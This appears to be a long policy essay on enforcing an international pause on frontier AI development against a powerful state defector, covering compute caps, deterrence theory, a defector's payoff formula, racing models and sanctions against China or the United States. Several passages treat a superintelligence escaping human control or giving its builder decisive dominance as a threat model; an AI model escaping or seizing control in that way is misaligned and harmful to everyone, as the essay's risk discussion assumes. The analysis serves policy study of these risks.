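# Enforcing an international pause on AI development against a powerful defector

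## What a pause would forbid and who could break it

An international pause on AI development is a proposed agreement between states to temporarily stop or cap the development of AI systems beyond a stated level. It would cover frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at the time, and leave most other uses of AI alone. No such agreement is in force as of December 2026. The United States and China, home to the companies with the leading models, have started to talk about AI risks, but neither has promised to slow down.

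Developers build a frontier model in stages. The first and most expensive is pretraining, in which many thousands of specialised chips process a huge body of text and other data for weeks or months, and the model acquires its basic abilities. A pause would most naturally begin by limiting the computing power, or compute, that anyone may use for one training run at this stage. Inspectors cannot enforce such a limit without knowing where the chips are, so the draft treaties also regulate who may run large clusters of them.

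A pause would also have to stop some research. Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so a fixed limit on compute restricts them less as methods improve. AI systems now do part of this research. Researchers from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that measures AI capabilities, recently examined internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and they credited much of the gain to help from AI. A ban on such research would be harder to monitor than a ban on new data centres, because much less of a research programme is visible to satellites.

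A pause could also set its limit by what a model can do. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, prefers this approach to a compute cap for American law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera y Anthropic retrasa* reports that he would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, though he proposes no values for those thresholds. OpenAI wants to base its thresholds largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). A national regulator could probably impose a single method. Two rival states would find this harder, because inspectors can count chips from the outside, but a capability test requires access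 to the model, which its owner may not want to give.

Advocates of a pause believe that developers are building systems they cannot reliably control, and that safety research needs time to catch up. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, but the laboratories carried on. VOA, the American state broadcaster, reported that in November 2026 Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, urged Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz takes a similar position in *Being Against Handoverism*, because every other plan he knows of either ends with AI systems in charge or looks at least as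 doomed.

Amodei wants the industry to slow down but rejects a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he warned that not building AI would forgo its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", adding that he thinks developers can build AI safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. His argument about authoritarian powers depends on how well a pause could be enforced. A pause that binds only the states that choose to keep it gives the lead to those that do not. If the members could reliably stop a violator, much of that argument would no longer apply, although his other reasons would remain.

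### Four kinds of defector

Defecting means doing what the pause forbids. A defector might train a model in secret, announce that it no longer accepts the limit, or withdraw formally and then start training. How hard a defector is to stop depends mostly on who it is.

A company is the easiest party to restrain, provided that its government wants to do so. The government can refuse a licence, go to court or cut the power to a data centre. Amodei wants US regulators to have similar powers. Under his proposal, as Diario TI describes it, they could block releases, training runs and internal uses that pose an unacceptable risk. Compliance would be compulsory, as in aviation or medicines, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. OpenAI has its own reason to want common rules. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026),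 it complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. A law enforced by inspectors could remove that uncertainty within one country.

A government that sides with the company might hide the project, or merely decline to look at it, because it wants the result. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman observe that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. A government that agrees has a motive to shield its best laboratory. Foreign governments have no police on its territory and can only put pressure on the government itself, so one firm's violation becomes a dispute between states.

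If a weak state breaks the pause, the imbalance of power favours the enforcers. A small country that hosts a large data centre full of imported chips, for example, needs foreign suppliers for replacements and spare parts, and the larger members of the pause can cut it off. As a last resort, they can threaten force without fearing a nuclear response. But enforcement can still fail. North Korea was poor and isolated when it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and it tested a nuclear weapon three years later.

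The imbalance disappears against a great power with nuclear weapons. The United States and China have their own data centres, their own engineers and at least some capacity to make their own chips. Each trades so much with the rest of the world that any country cutting off trade with it would also hurt itself. Each can veto any binding measure in the United Nations Security Council. An attack on data centres in either country would risk a nuclear war. Because no stronger third party could enforce a pause between the two, each would be the other's main enforcer and also the most likely defector.

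Both also have reasons to think the prize is enormous. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said at an event hosted by the conservative outlet Breitbart that if China pulled away from the United States on AI, "nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race*). A remark like that is poor evidence of what his government would risk. Still, a government that believed it literally would be very hard to deter with penalties, because it would consider any penalty less important than falling behind.

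The AI race is close enough that a violation could change who leads. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If American companies paused while China secretly continued at its present speed, China would catch up within about a year. It might take much longer, because a hidden programme would probably move more slowly than an open one. An American defector would already be ahead and could widen its lead from the first day.

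### Deterring, denying and compelling

Glenn Snyder, in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), distinguished two ways to discourage an attack, and both apply to a pause. Deterrence by punishment means threatening a penalty that outweighs the gain. The members of a pause might announce that any state that trains a model above the ceiling will lose access to their markets and chip-making equipment. Deterrence by denial means making the act unlikely to succeed. The same members might keep all large clusters of AI chips at declared sites where inspectors can switch them off, so that a forbidden training run would probably stop before it produced anything useful.

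Snyder noticed that a would-be attacker judges threats of denial and punishment differently. It assesses denial mainly by looking at what the defender can do. To assess punishment, it has to guess what the defender will want to do once the harm has happened, when retaliation may only make things worse. That guess is especially uncertain with AI, since the defector might by then have the system the pause was meant to prevent. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a proposed regime in which rivals threaten to disable each other's bids for AI dominance, tries to avoid this problem by acting before the system is finished.

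In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling added a second distinction, between deterrence, which persuades someone not to start, and compellence, a word he coined for making someone stop or undo what they have done. A state that warns another not to begin a training run above the ceiling is making a deterrent threat, and it can then wait. Demanding that the other state shut down by Friday a run it began in March is compellence. Such a demand needs a deadline, or the target can keep stalling, and it usually requires the threatening state to act first and keep up the pressure until the target gives way.

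Compellence is generally harder than deterrence. A government that never starts a training run can claim that it never meant to, whereas one that shuts down a run under an ultimatum backs down publicly and may worry that more demands will follow. If members of a pause discover a violation late, they can no longer deter it and have to compel the violator to stop. They would have to rely on compellence from the start against a state that never joined and already has a large programme under way.

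Either sort of threat needs to be credible, meaning that the target believes the threatening state would carry it out. Suppose that the United States threatened to bomb a Chinese data centre if a certain training run continued. Chinese leaders would hardly doubt that American missiles could reach it, but they might well doubt that an American president would risk nuclear war over a run whose results could be disappointing. If they doubted it enough, they would continue the run, and the United States would have to choose between starting a war and backing down.

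The last of these ideas, breakout time, comes from nuclear arms control, where it means how long a country would need to make enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to stretch it from two or three months to at least a year. For a pause, it is the time a defector needs, from the start of its violation, to reach the capability the pause was meant to prevent. A state that has kept its chips in place, along with a model just below the limit, might need four months to train the next one. If the other members took two months to notice and another three to agree on a response, they would be a month too late. The delay matters because a finished model is a file of numbers, its weights, which its owner can copy to any number of places. Theft can shorten breakout time further, since a state that steals a foreign model's weights skips the months of training.

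### The position in December 2026

American and Chinese leaders have discussed AI repeatedly this year. In September, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at the White House to create a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Some have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would call for using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

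Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November that he expected the two governments to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology under human control. He also said that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development (ChinaTechNews.com, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). Shared testing methods might help inspectors in a future pause, and an alert channel could keep an accident from looking like an attack, but neither limits what the two countries may build.

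Trump and Xi met again at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, held on 18 and 19 November. Bessent afterwards told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. The public therefore has only Bessent's account of an oral understanding, which covers how armed forces use AI and does not limit how capable a system anyone may train. Trump said at the summit that AI needed watching, but he has also declared that the United States opposes "anything to control or stifle" it, which seems to rule out a pause as long as he holds that position. The Straits Times expected the two presidents to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

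The only recent slowdowns come from companies. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches human intentions). He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if he is not satisfied by January. UA.News noted that smaller-scale research continues, and Diario TI reported that Amodei presents the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. He regards six weeks as very substantial in so close a race. However, Anthropic can reverse the decision whenever it likes, and no foreign government has any right to check on it.

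Amodei also asks for legislation. According to Diario TI, one of his proposals is an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which developers could not use a much more capable new model to help build its successors, except for safety work. He wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips. This plan would manage a competition in which the United States stays ahead, and China would have to accept being behind.

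OpenAI replied within hours. It proposed evolving limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become, and said developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. It also cited its decision in September to pause the training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost". The company said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to say the same. UA.News noted that OpenAI did not explain what role governments would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

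## When breaking the pause looks worth the risk

A government that has joined a pause can keep complying, or it can try to finish a forbidden system before anyone stops it. Its choice depends on its guesses about the project and the other members. Writing those guesses as a formula shows which ones an enforcer might be able to change. The formula below is an original illustration, and its numbers are round figures chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimates.

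### The defector's calculation

The calculation starts with the prize. Let V be what a superintelligence under its control would be worth to the government, and L what the government would lose if the system escaped control and caused a catastrophe. If r is the chance of that catastrophe, a finished system is worth (1 − r)V − rL on average. The project may not get that far, so the government multiplies this value by s, the chance of finishing before the other members stop it. It then subtracts dP, where P is the penalty and d the chance that the other members catch the violation and actually punish it. What remains has to beat U, the value of continuing to comply. Defection pays when

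s[(1 − r)V − rL] − dP > U

Suppose that V and L are both 100, that r is 10%, and that U is zero, so compliance brings neither gain nor loss. A finished system is then worth 90 − 10 = 80, and an even chance of finishing makes the attempt worth 40. If the other members punish four violations in five (d = 0.8), they need a penalty above 50, or half the value of a controlled superintelligence, because 0.8 × 50 = 40. A government that took Bessent's remark about losing the AI race literally would struggle to imagine a trade embargo half as damaging as losing. This calculation does not settle whether sanctions have ever hurt a great power that much.

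The calculation so far assumes that the defector is punished whether or not its project succeeds, which may overstate the enforcers' power. A state with a working superintelligence might be able to protect its economy from sanctions or frighten off anyone who tried to impose them. If success makes the defector immune, the other members can punish only failed attempts, and the expected penalty falls from dP to d(1 − s)P. If the project has an even chance of success, the penalty needed to deter it doubles from 50 to 100.

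| Chance of finishing (s) | Value of the attempt before any penalty | Penalty needed without immunity | Penalty needed if success brings immunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| 50% | 40 | 50 | 100 |
| 90% | 72 | 90 | 900 |

A penalty of 900 would be nine times as bad as the catastrophe in the same calculation, and no government could make such a threat believable. But when the project will probably fail, immunity hardly matters and a modest penalty is enough. Cutting the project's chance of finishing from 90% to 10% would reduce the penalty needed from 900 to 11, so an enforcer would gain far more by doing this than by seeking harsher sanctions. How far sabotage or an attack could lower that chance depends on how long each would delay the project.

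Complete immunity is an extreme assumption because it requires a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could dominate everyone else. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that this advantage would come merely from being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of cognitive work. They suggest that the winner might need to be many steps ahead, and that rivals could steal its model or attack its data centres before the gap grew that wide. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. If these doubts are right, the penalty needed lies between the last two columns, and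 V is smaller too. But a government considering defection acts on its own estimate of the prize, which may be much higher.

### Fear that the rival is cheating

Setting the value of compliance, U, at zero suits a government that trusts the other members. A government that suspects a rival of running a hidden project may expect to lose everything by complying. Suppose its U is −40, which could represent a 40% chance of a defeat worth −100. At even odds of finishing and without immunity, the penalty needed to deter it then rises from 50 to 100, because defecting now also offers a way to avoid the expected defeat.

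That doubling is slightly too pessimistic because it counts a defector that the others stop as having escaped the danger that made it defect. If the defector's rival is in fact cheating, a failed attempt leaves the defector facing the same −40 as before, and the penalty needed is 75. Fear makes enforcement harder in either case. A bigger threat doesn't reduce that fear, but good evidence that the rival is complying would, so inspections help to deter a state even when they catch nobody.

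*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example in which fear is the only motive. The United States is about to finish a superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it in a way that threatens human survival. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. China would then either lose control or dominate the United States, and the American government considers these equally bad. Because 10% is less than 20%, the United States goes ahead, and would do so even if it had no other use for the system.

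The same thing can happen in the formula. If r is raised to 60%, a finished system is worth −20, so the government expects its own project to do more harm than good. With an even chance of finishing, the attempt is worth −10, or −30 if failure leaves the government exposed to its rival. Both are better than −40, so the project goes ahead unless someone threatens a penalty.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they note that Washington has allowed Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, to ship its H200 chip to China under certain conditions. They also quote Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and warn that such talk could push China into a race it has not yet joined. For the two governments, this evidence is mildly reassuring about the present but less so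 about a future pause, when a project that broke the rules would be hidden and the absence of visible racing would prove little.

### How dangerous the prize looks

Governments may differ most in their estimates of r, the probability that a finished system causes a catastrophe. If V is the value of controlled success and L is the loss from a catastrophe, the expected value of a finished system falls to zero when r reaches V/(V + L). This break-even point is 50% if a catastrophe is as bad as controlled success is good, and about 9% if it is ten times as bad. Someone who counts human extinction as a loss would probably put L higher still.

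Suppose that L is ten times V, the odds of finishing are again even, and U is zero. Deterring a leader who thinks r is 1% then takes a penalty of about 56, but if the same leader thinks r is 9%, almost no penalty is needed. Raising the leader's estimate of r by eight percentage points therefore deters about as much as a penalty worth more than half the prize.

Researchers disagree about r by much more than eight points. Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants a halt, regard loss of control, probably followed by human extinction, as the default outcome of building superintelligence soon (*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, 2025). On their view r is above one half, and no informed government would want the prize even if catastrophe were only as bad as success is good. Amodei thinks that developers can build AI safely. The respondents to a survey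 of more than 2,700 AI researchers fall between these views. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to a disaster on the scale of extinction. With L at ten times V, those respondents should not want the prize, though the rest might.

A pause can fail even if the average government thinks breaking it is too risky. Rendall and colleagues mention the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious of several parties decides the outcome because any one of them can act alone. Among governments with different estimates of r, the one with the lowest estimate is the most likely to cheat and also the most likely to have got r wrong.

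Opinions could still move in the pause's favour. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments already take the danger more seriously. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks later that year, and the safety institutes that followed. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, before Trump, who opposes controls on AI, returned to office. Public institutions devoted to a risk are also weak evidence of how likely a leader would think disaster was when deciding whether to cheat.

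### The argument that racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman try to persuade the would-be racer by granting two assumptions behind the case for racing. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and the second is that governments are rational and understand this. They argue that both assumptions make the race much more dangerous than its supporters admit.

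If the winner could disarm everyone else, its rivals would have good reason to attack before it finished. A racer could avoid this only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, could not see its progress, or thought they might still win. The first possibility contradicts the assumptions. The second is unlikely, because a project of that size leaves traces in energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers. In the third, the race would be very close and the racer would have no time to spare for safety.

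A country that breaks the pause and avoids war may still lose control of its AI. To beat every other military and every other advanced AI, a system would probably have to improve extremely fast, which would leave very little time to check that control methods still work. Even a system that stayed under control could ruin the country that built it, because whoever commanded it, perhaps one company or one part of the security services, would be far more powerful than any court or parliament.

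Each of these dangers changes a different part of the defector's calculation. The threat of attack lowers s and adds to the penalty. The speed of the race raises r. The concentration of power lowers V, at least for a government that wants to remain a democracy. A ruler who expects to command the system personally might see that concentration as a benefit.

The two authors conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the state that holds back gets 0. (Their table prints these last two payoffs in the reverse of the usual order, but the text makes the meaning clear.) Each side therefore wants to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would do better by racing no matter what the other did.

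Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar position in steps. They start with payoffs that a supporter of racing might accept. They then lower the payoff for both sides racing because of the risks, and the payoff for racing alone because they doubt that the winner would dominate.

| Outcome for one state | Supporter's view | After counting the risks | After doubting that the winner dominates |
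|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy in the last column, but this is true only of strict dominance. If the rival holds back, racing and restraint both yield 3, and if the rival races, racing yields 1 and restraint yields 0. They intend only the order of these numbers to matter, but the order is enough to show that a state never does worse by racing. Their case therefore depends on their next argument, that racing makes the rival more likely to race and that deterrence and cooperation can keep the rival from racing.

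Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe enforcement as a way to change what the defecting party gets. In the last column, where the payoffs are tied, even a small penalty for defecting would make restraint the better choice when the other side is also restrained. They nevertheless think that enforcement would have to be very strong, perhaps reacting to small deviations, because the other side might gain a decisive advantage. They find few concrete proposals for such enforcement.

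A leader may read all this and still think that r is 1%. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but they argue that it becomes more likely if superintelligence would give a decisive advantage. That is plausible, but a leader whose own engineers claim to have solved the problem can start with an estimate so low that it is still low after being raised. The danger of war remains, but it restrains this leader only if rivals would really attack.

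Another leader might accept that r is high and consider defeat just as bad. Rendall and colleagues quote a passage by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed mutual assured AI malfunction, that recalls the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red". Officials who reason like this might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind. They would compare how likely each disaster is, as in the example of the 10% and 20% risks. In a trust dilemma, they can avoid racing only if they become confident that the other side is holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no stand on whether a state should race when its rival is certain to, and they call such certainty unrealistic, though a frightened government may feel certain anyway.

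The argument does not cover a third kind of leader, one who wants supremacy for its own sake. Katzke and Futerman assume that states mainly want to survive, not to dominate. That fits the official reasons for racing, which are nearly always about not letting the other side win. For a leader who wanted supremacy, V would be very large, and assurances about the rival would not reduce it.

The argument that racing defeats itself therefore works best on governments that are already worried about AI and would join a pause willingly. It may keep them in the pause, but it is much weaker against a determined defector. The literature behind it is also narrower than it looks, because Leonard Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, wrote or co-wrote three of the papers discussed here, including the one by Roussel and colleagues.

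### Cutting corners to finish first

The formal study of this problem goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. It models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can improve its chances of finishing first by skimping on safety. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

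In *Racing to the precipice*, adding teams and increasing the enmity between them can both make a disaster more likely, especially if taking risks helps a team more than skill does. The danger also grows as teams learn more about each other's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows that skipping some safety precautions might put it ahead.

The same temptation exists under a pause. So far s and r have been independent, but a defector can raise both by dropping safety tests. Suppose this increases its chance of finishing from 50% to 70% and its risk of catastrophe from 10% to 20%. With V and L at 100, the value of the attempt rises from 0.5 × 80 = 40 to 0.7 × 60 = 42. The defector gains slightly, but the overall chance that its project ends in catastrophe nearly triples, from 5% to 14%. If enforcers leave it only a few months, they give it a reason to drop the tests.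 They may stop more projects, but the ones they miss will probably be more dangerous.

The 2013 model's result about information may not apply to a pause. If it does, it is a problem for inspectors, who need to learn a great deal about each side's AI projects. The teams in the model have no agreement to keep and nobody to punish them, so knowledge about each other can only help them race. Under a pause, the same knowledge could show that nobody is racing. Inspectors might reduce the danger by confirming that each side is below the limit without revealing how close it is.

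### Why a leader and a laggard gain differently

Roussel and colleagues adapted the 2013 model to a moratorium on superintelligence. Each of two states either pauses or races, instead of choosing a level of safety, and a catastrophe can be worse than losing. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W, and a catastrophe −C to both states. W measures how much the winner gains over the loser. If q is the risk of catastrophe when a state wins, and q′ the risk when its rival wins, the state can expect

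(chance of winning) × [(1 − q) − qC] + (chance of losing) × [(1 − q′)(1 − W) − q′C]

The first bracket is the value of a finished system from the formula above, with V = 1 and L = C. Racing speeds up a state's development but carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on expert surveys, while pausing carries no such risk.

Their equations give thresholds for two equally strong states when the winner takes everything and capability largely decides who wins (W = 1 and σ = 0.1). Both states race when C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it expects the other to, which is the trust dilemma again. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

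If one state has a lead that would win it 88% of contests in which both made the same choice, it will pause whenever its rival does, however small C is, because it expects to win anyway. The laggard will join the pause only if C is above about 3.6. When C is between roughly 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses even though the laggard races. The paper calls this situation "Subversion". Critics of a pause fear this outcome, in which the more responsible state waits while its rival tries to overtake it.

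The model has no inspections or punishments, and each state chooses only once. It therefore describes subversion of a pause without enforcement. A penalty on the laggard would reduce that subversion. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, estimated in 2026 that China is about 6 to 7 months behind the United States in AI, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work. The first figure is based largely on the research group Epoch's finding of an average lag of seven months between public releases. American companies often keep their best models private for months, so ChinaTalk suspects that the real lead is about two months longer.

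The second figure is based on chips. According to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese counterparts. Past trends suggest that this alone should put them 13 months ahead. The think tank estimates that Chinese developers recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. ChinaTalk suspects that followers gain somewhat more than that. A follower can also buy last year's training data cheaply, copy methods that others have tested, and steal secrets.

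These figures are rough because the institute had little direct evidence on distillation. The companies are also trying to block distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the data available to distillers by 90 to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them.

Even so, they suggest that a Chinese defector would progress more slowly than its recent record implies. It could learn from existing American models until it reached the level at which the Americans had stopped. Beyond that, it would have no newer models to copy and far fewer chips, and it would have to hide the project. Its s would be lower and its breakout time longer than if it could keep learning from new American models. It would also worry more that American companies might be cheating too, because they could move much faster.

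An American defector would have the opposite advantages. It would start at the limit with most of the chips. If it kept its new models secret, Chinese developers could not learn from them, so it would increase its lead while removing their main means of catching up. ChinaTalk argues that longer waits before public release would probably preserve the American lead and might widen it. Its article is about a unilateral American slowdown, not cheating on a treaty, but the mechanism is the same.

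The terms of the pause could change these incentives. If it froze each country at its current level, China would have to accept being behind and might see cheating as its only way to catch up. If it capped every country at the American level, China could spend the first six or seven months catching up legally and would have little reason to cheat until then. The United States would lose its lead while complying, and would probably be most tempted to defect shortly before China caught up.

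## Sanctions and trade restrictions against a great power

In January 1961 Fred Iklé, a strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, published "After Detection—What?" Negotiators were then arguing about how to catch a country that broke a proposed ban on nuclear tests, and Iklé thought they were neglecting what would happen next. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) recounts his warning that even near-certain detection will not deter a government that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the reaction.

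The members of an AI pause would face the same problem. Finding a forbidden training run doesn't stop it, and the run continues while governments confer. In the payoff formula, d counts only violations that the other members both detect and punish, so d is zero if they detect every violation but punish none.

Iklé had little faith in world opinion, because people forget quickly. He expected economic and political sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones. He also doubted that sanctions would last, since the injured country would often have other business with the violator that mattered more to it than punishing a violation that had already happened. He did not think sanctions would achieve much without military measures behind them.

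*The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, an earlier RAND Corporation study (Iklé 1960), divides those military measures into two groups. An injured country can restore the position it would have had without the treaty, or it can go further and leave the violator worse off. Iklé thought restoration a weak deterrent because a cheat who expects nothing worse can reason "heads you lose, tails we're even", as he put it in 1961. Going further deters better, but the injured country has to accept higher military spending and a more intense arms race.

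*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI. Shlomit Wagman once chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. She considers perfect verification impossible and wants a pact that makes cheating detectable, with penalties large enough to make compliance the rational choice. The penalties other members could impose depend on what they can take away from the cheater.

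### The available penalties

The members can impose five main economic and political penalties. The speeds and costs below are rough judgements and assume the defector is China or the United States.

| Penalty | How soon it hurts | Cost to the punisher | How the target can retaliate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tariffs and import bans | Months, as orders dry up | Higher prices and lost suppliers | Tariffs and boycotts |
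| Freezing foreign assets | Days | Other governments may move their reserves elsewhere | Seizing foreign companies' factories and accounts |
| Banning exports of chips and chip-making equipment | At once for rented computing, years for chips already installed | Lost sales | Withholding rare earths and other key materials |
| Ending shared benefits, such as joint research and access to models | At once for online services, not at all for downloaded models | Loss of the target's contributions | Withholding its own research |
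| Resuming AI development | As long as the other members need to restart | The dangers the pause was meant to avoid | Racing faster |

The defector could veto sanctions or trade restrictions in the Security Council. The other members would then have to form a coalition, and countries outside it could go on trading with the defector. Roberts adds that states rarely punish cheating that does not threaten them. Middle Eastern members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian members showed little interest in Iraq's. A superintelligence could threaten everyone, but many governments might not believe that in time to act.

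The United States could sanction China by restricting its access to chips, but this would work best against chips that China rents. In November 2026 Washington restricted overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and it required licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*. The Hang Seng Tech Index, which tracks Chinese technology shares listed in Hong Kong, fell 13% in two weeks, and Mint's *US officials keen to squeeze China's AI dreams should exercise caution* describes the loss of access as a severe blow. Investors were also reacting to a spying scandal around one of the data-centre operators. A supplier can switch off rented chips within hours, but chips already in China would keep working for years, so a government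 planning to defect would buy them beforehand.

The controls' longer-term effect is disputed. Muhammad Amir, in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, argues that they failed, because the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for Huawei phones within a year of Washington tightening them. This shows that China did not stop, but it is weak evidence of how far China would have got with free access to American chips. The roughly sixteenfold American advantage in computing power suggests that the controls did slow China down.

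Sanctions and trade restrictions are also expensive for the country imposing them. The Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* describes major collateral damage to American makers of chip-making equipment. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has estimated that the Chinese market is worth up to $50 billion a year to his company (cited in Esposito and Sergi, 2026, *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*). Companies with that much at stake will lobby against any penalty that shuts them out of the market.

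China's best reply is to withhold rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, electronics and weapons. China refines about 90% of the world's supply, according to Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend*. The metals earn little compared with what foreign factories make from them, so withholding them costs Beijing little. The Trivium China Podcast's *The China Chokepoints Nobody's Watching* adds that Chinese officials learn from export licences who buys what, which lets them raise or lower the pressure.

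In April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China restricted exports of several rare earths. In May, Ford closed its Chicago car plant for a week because it was short of rare-earth magnets. GZERO Media reports that Trump backed down when China retaliated. Fakti.bg's *The US needs China more than it wants* summarises a *Foreign Affairs* essay by the economist Adam Posen, who believes that China can do more damage than the United States at every level of a trade war. He says Washington made concessions on tariffs, technology controls and visas to restore the supply of rare earths. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) also attributes Washington's softer technology policy to this episode. The Asia Society expects that replacing even part of the Chinese supply will take many years and hundreds of billions of dollars.

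Ending shared benefits would probably put little pressure on a defector. Under a pause, Chinese developers would already have no new American models to learn from. The members could still exclude a defector from joint safety research, or from any scientific and medical AI they had agreed to share, but a government that expected to own a superintelligence within months would probably not care about losing these.

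### How often sanctions work

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, first appeared in 1985 and provides the best-known evidence on sanctions. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the target did what the sanctioning states wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They counted a case as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more. The third edition, published in 2007 with Barbara Oegg, covers 204 episodes since the First World War and counts 70 successes, or 34%.

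That average covers very different demands. Sanctions aimed at modest changes, such as the release of a prisoner, succeeded about half the time. Those meant to halt a military adventure succeeded in 21% of episodes, and those seeking other major policy changes in about 30%. A demand to give up a project that could decide who dominates the world clearly belongs with the harder ones.

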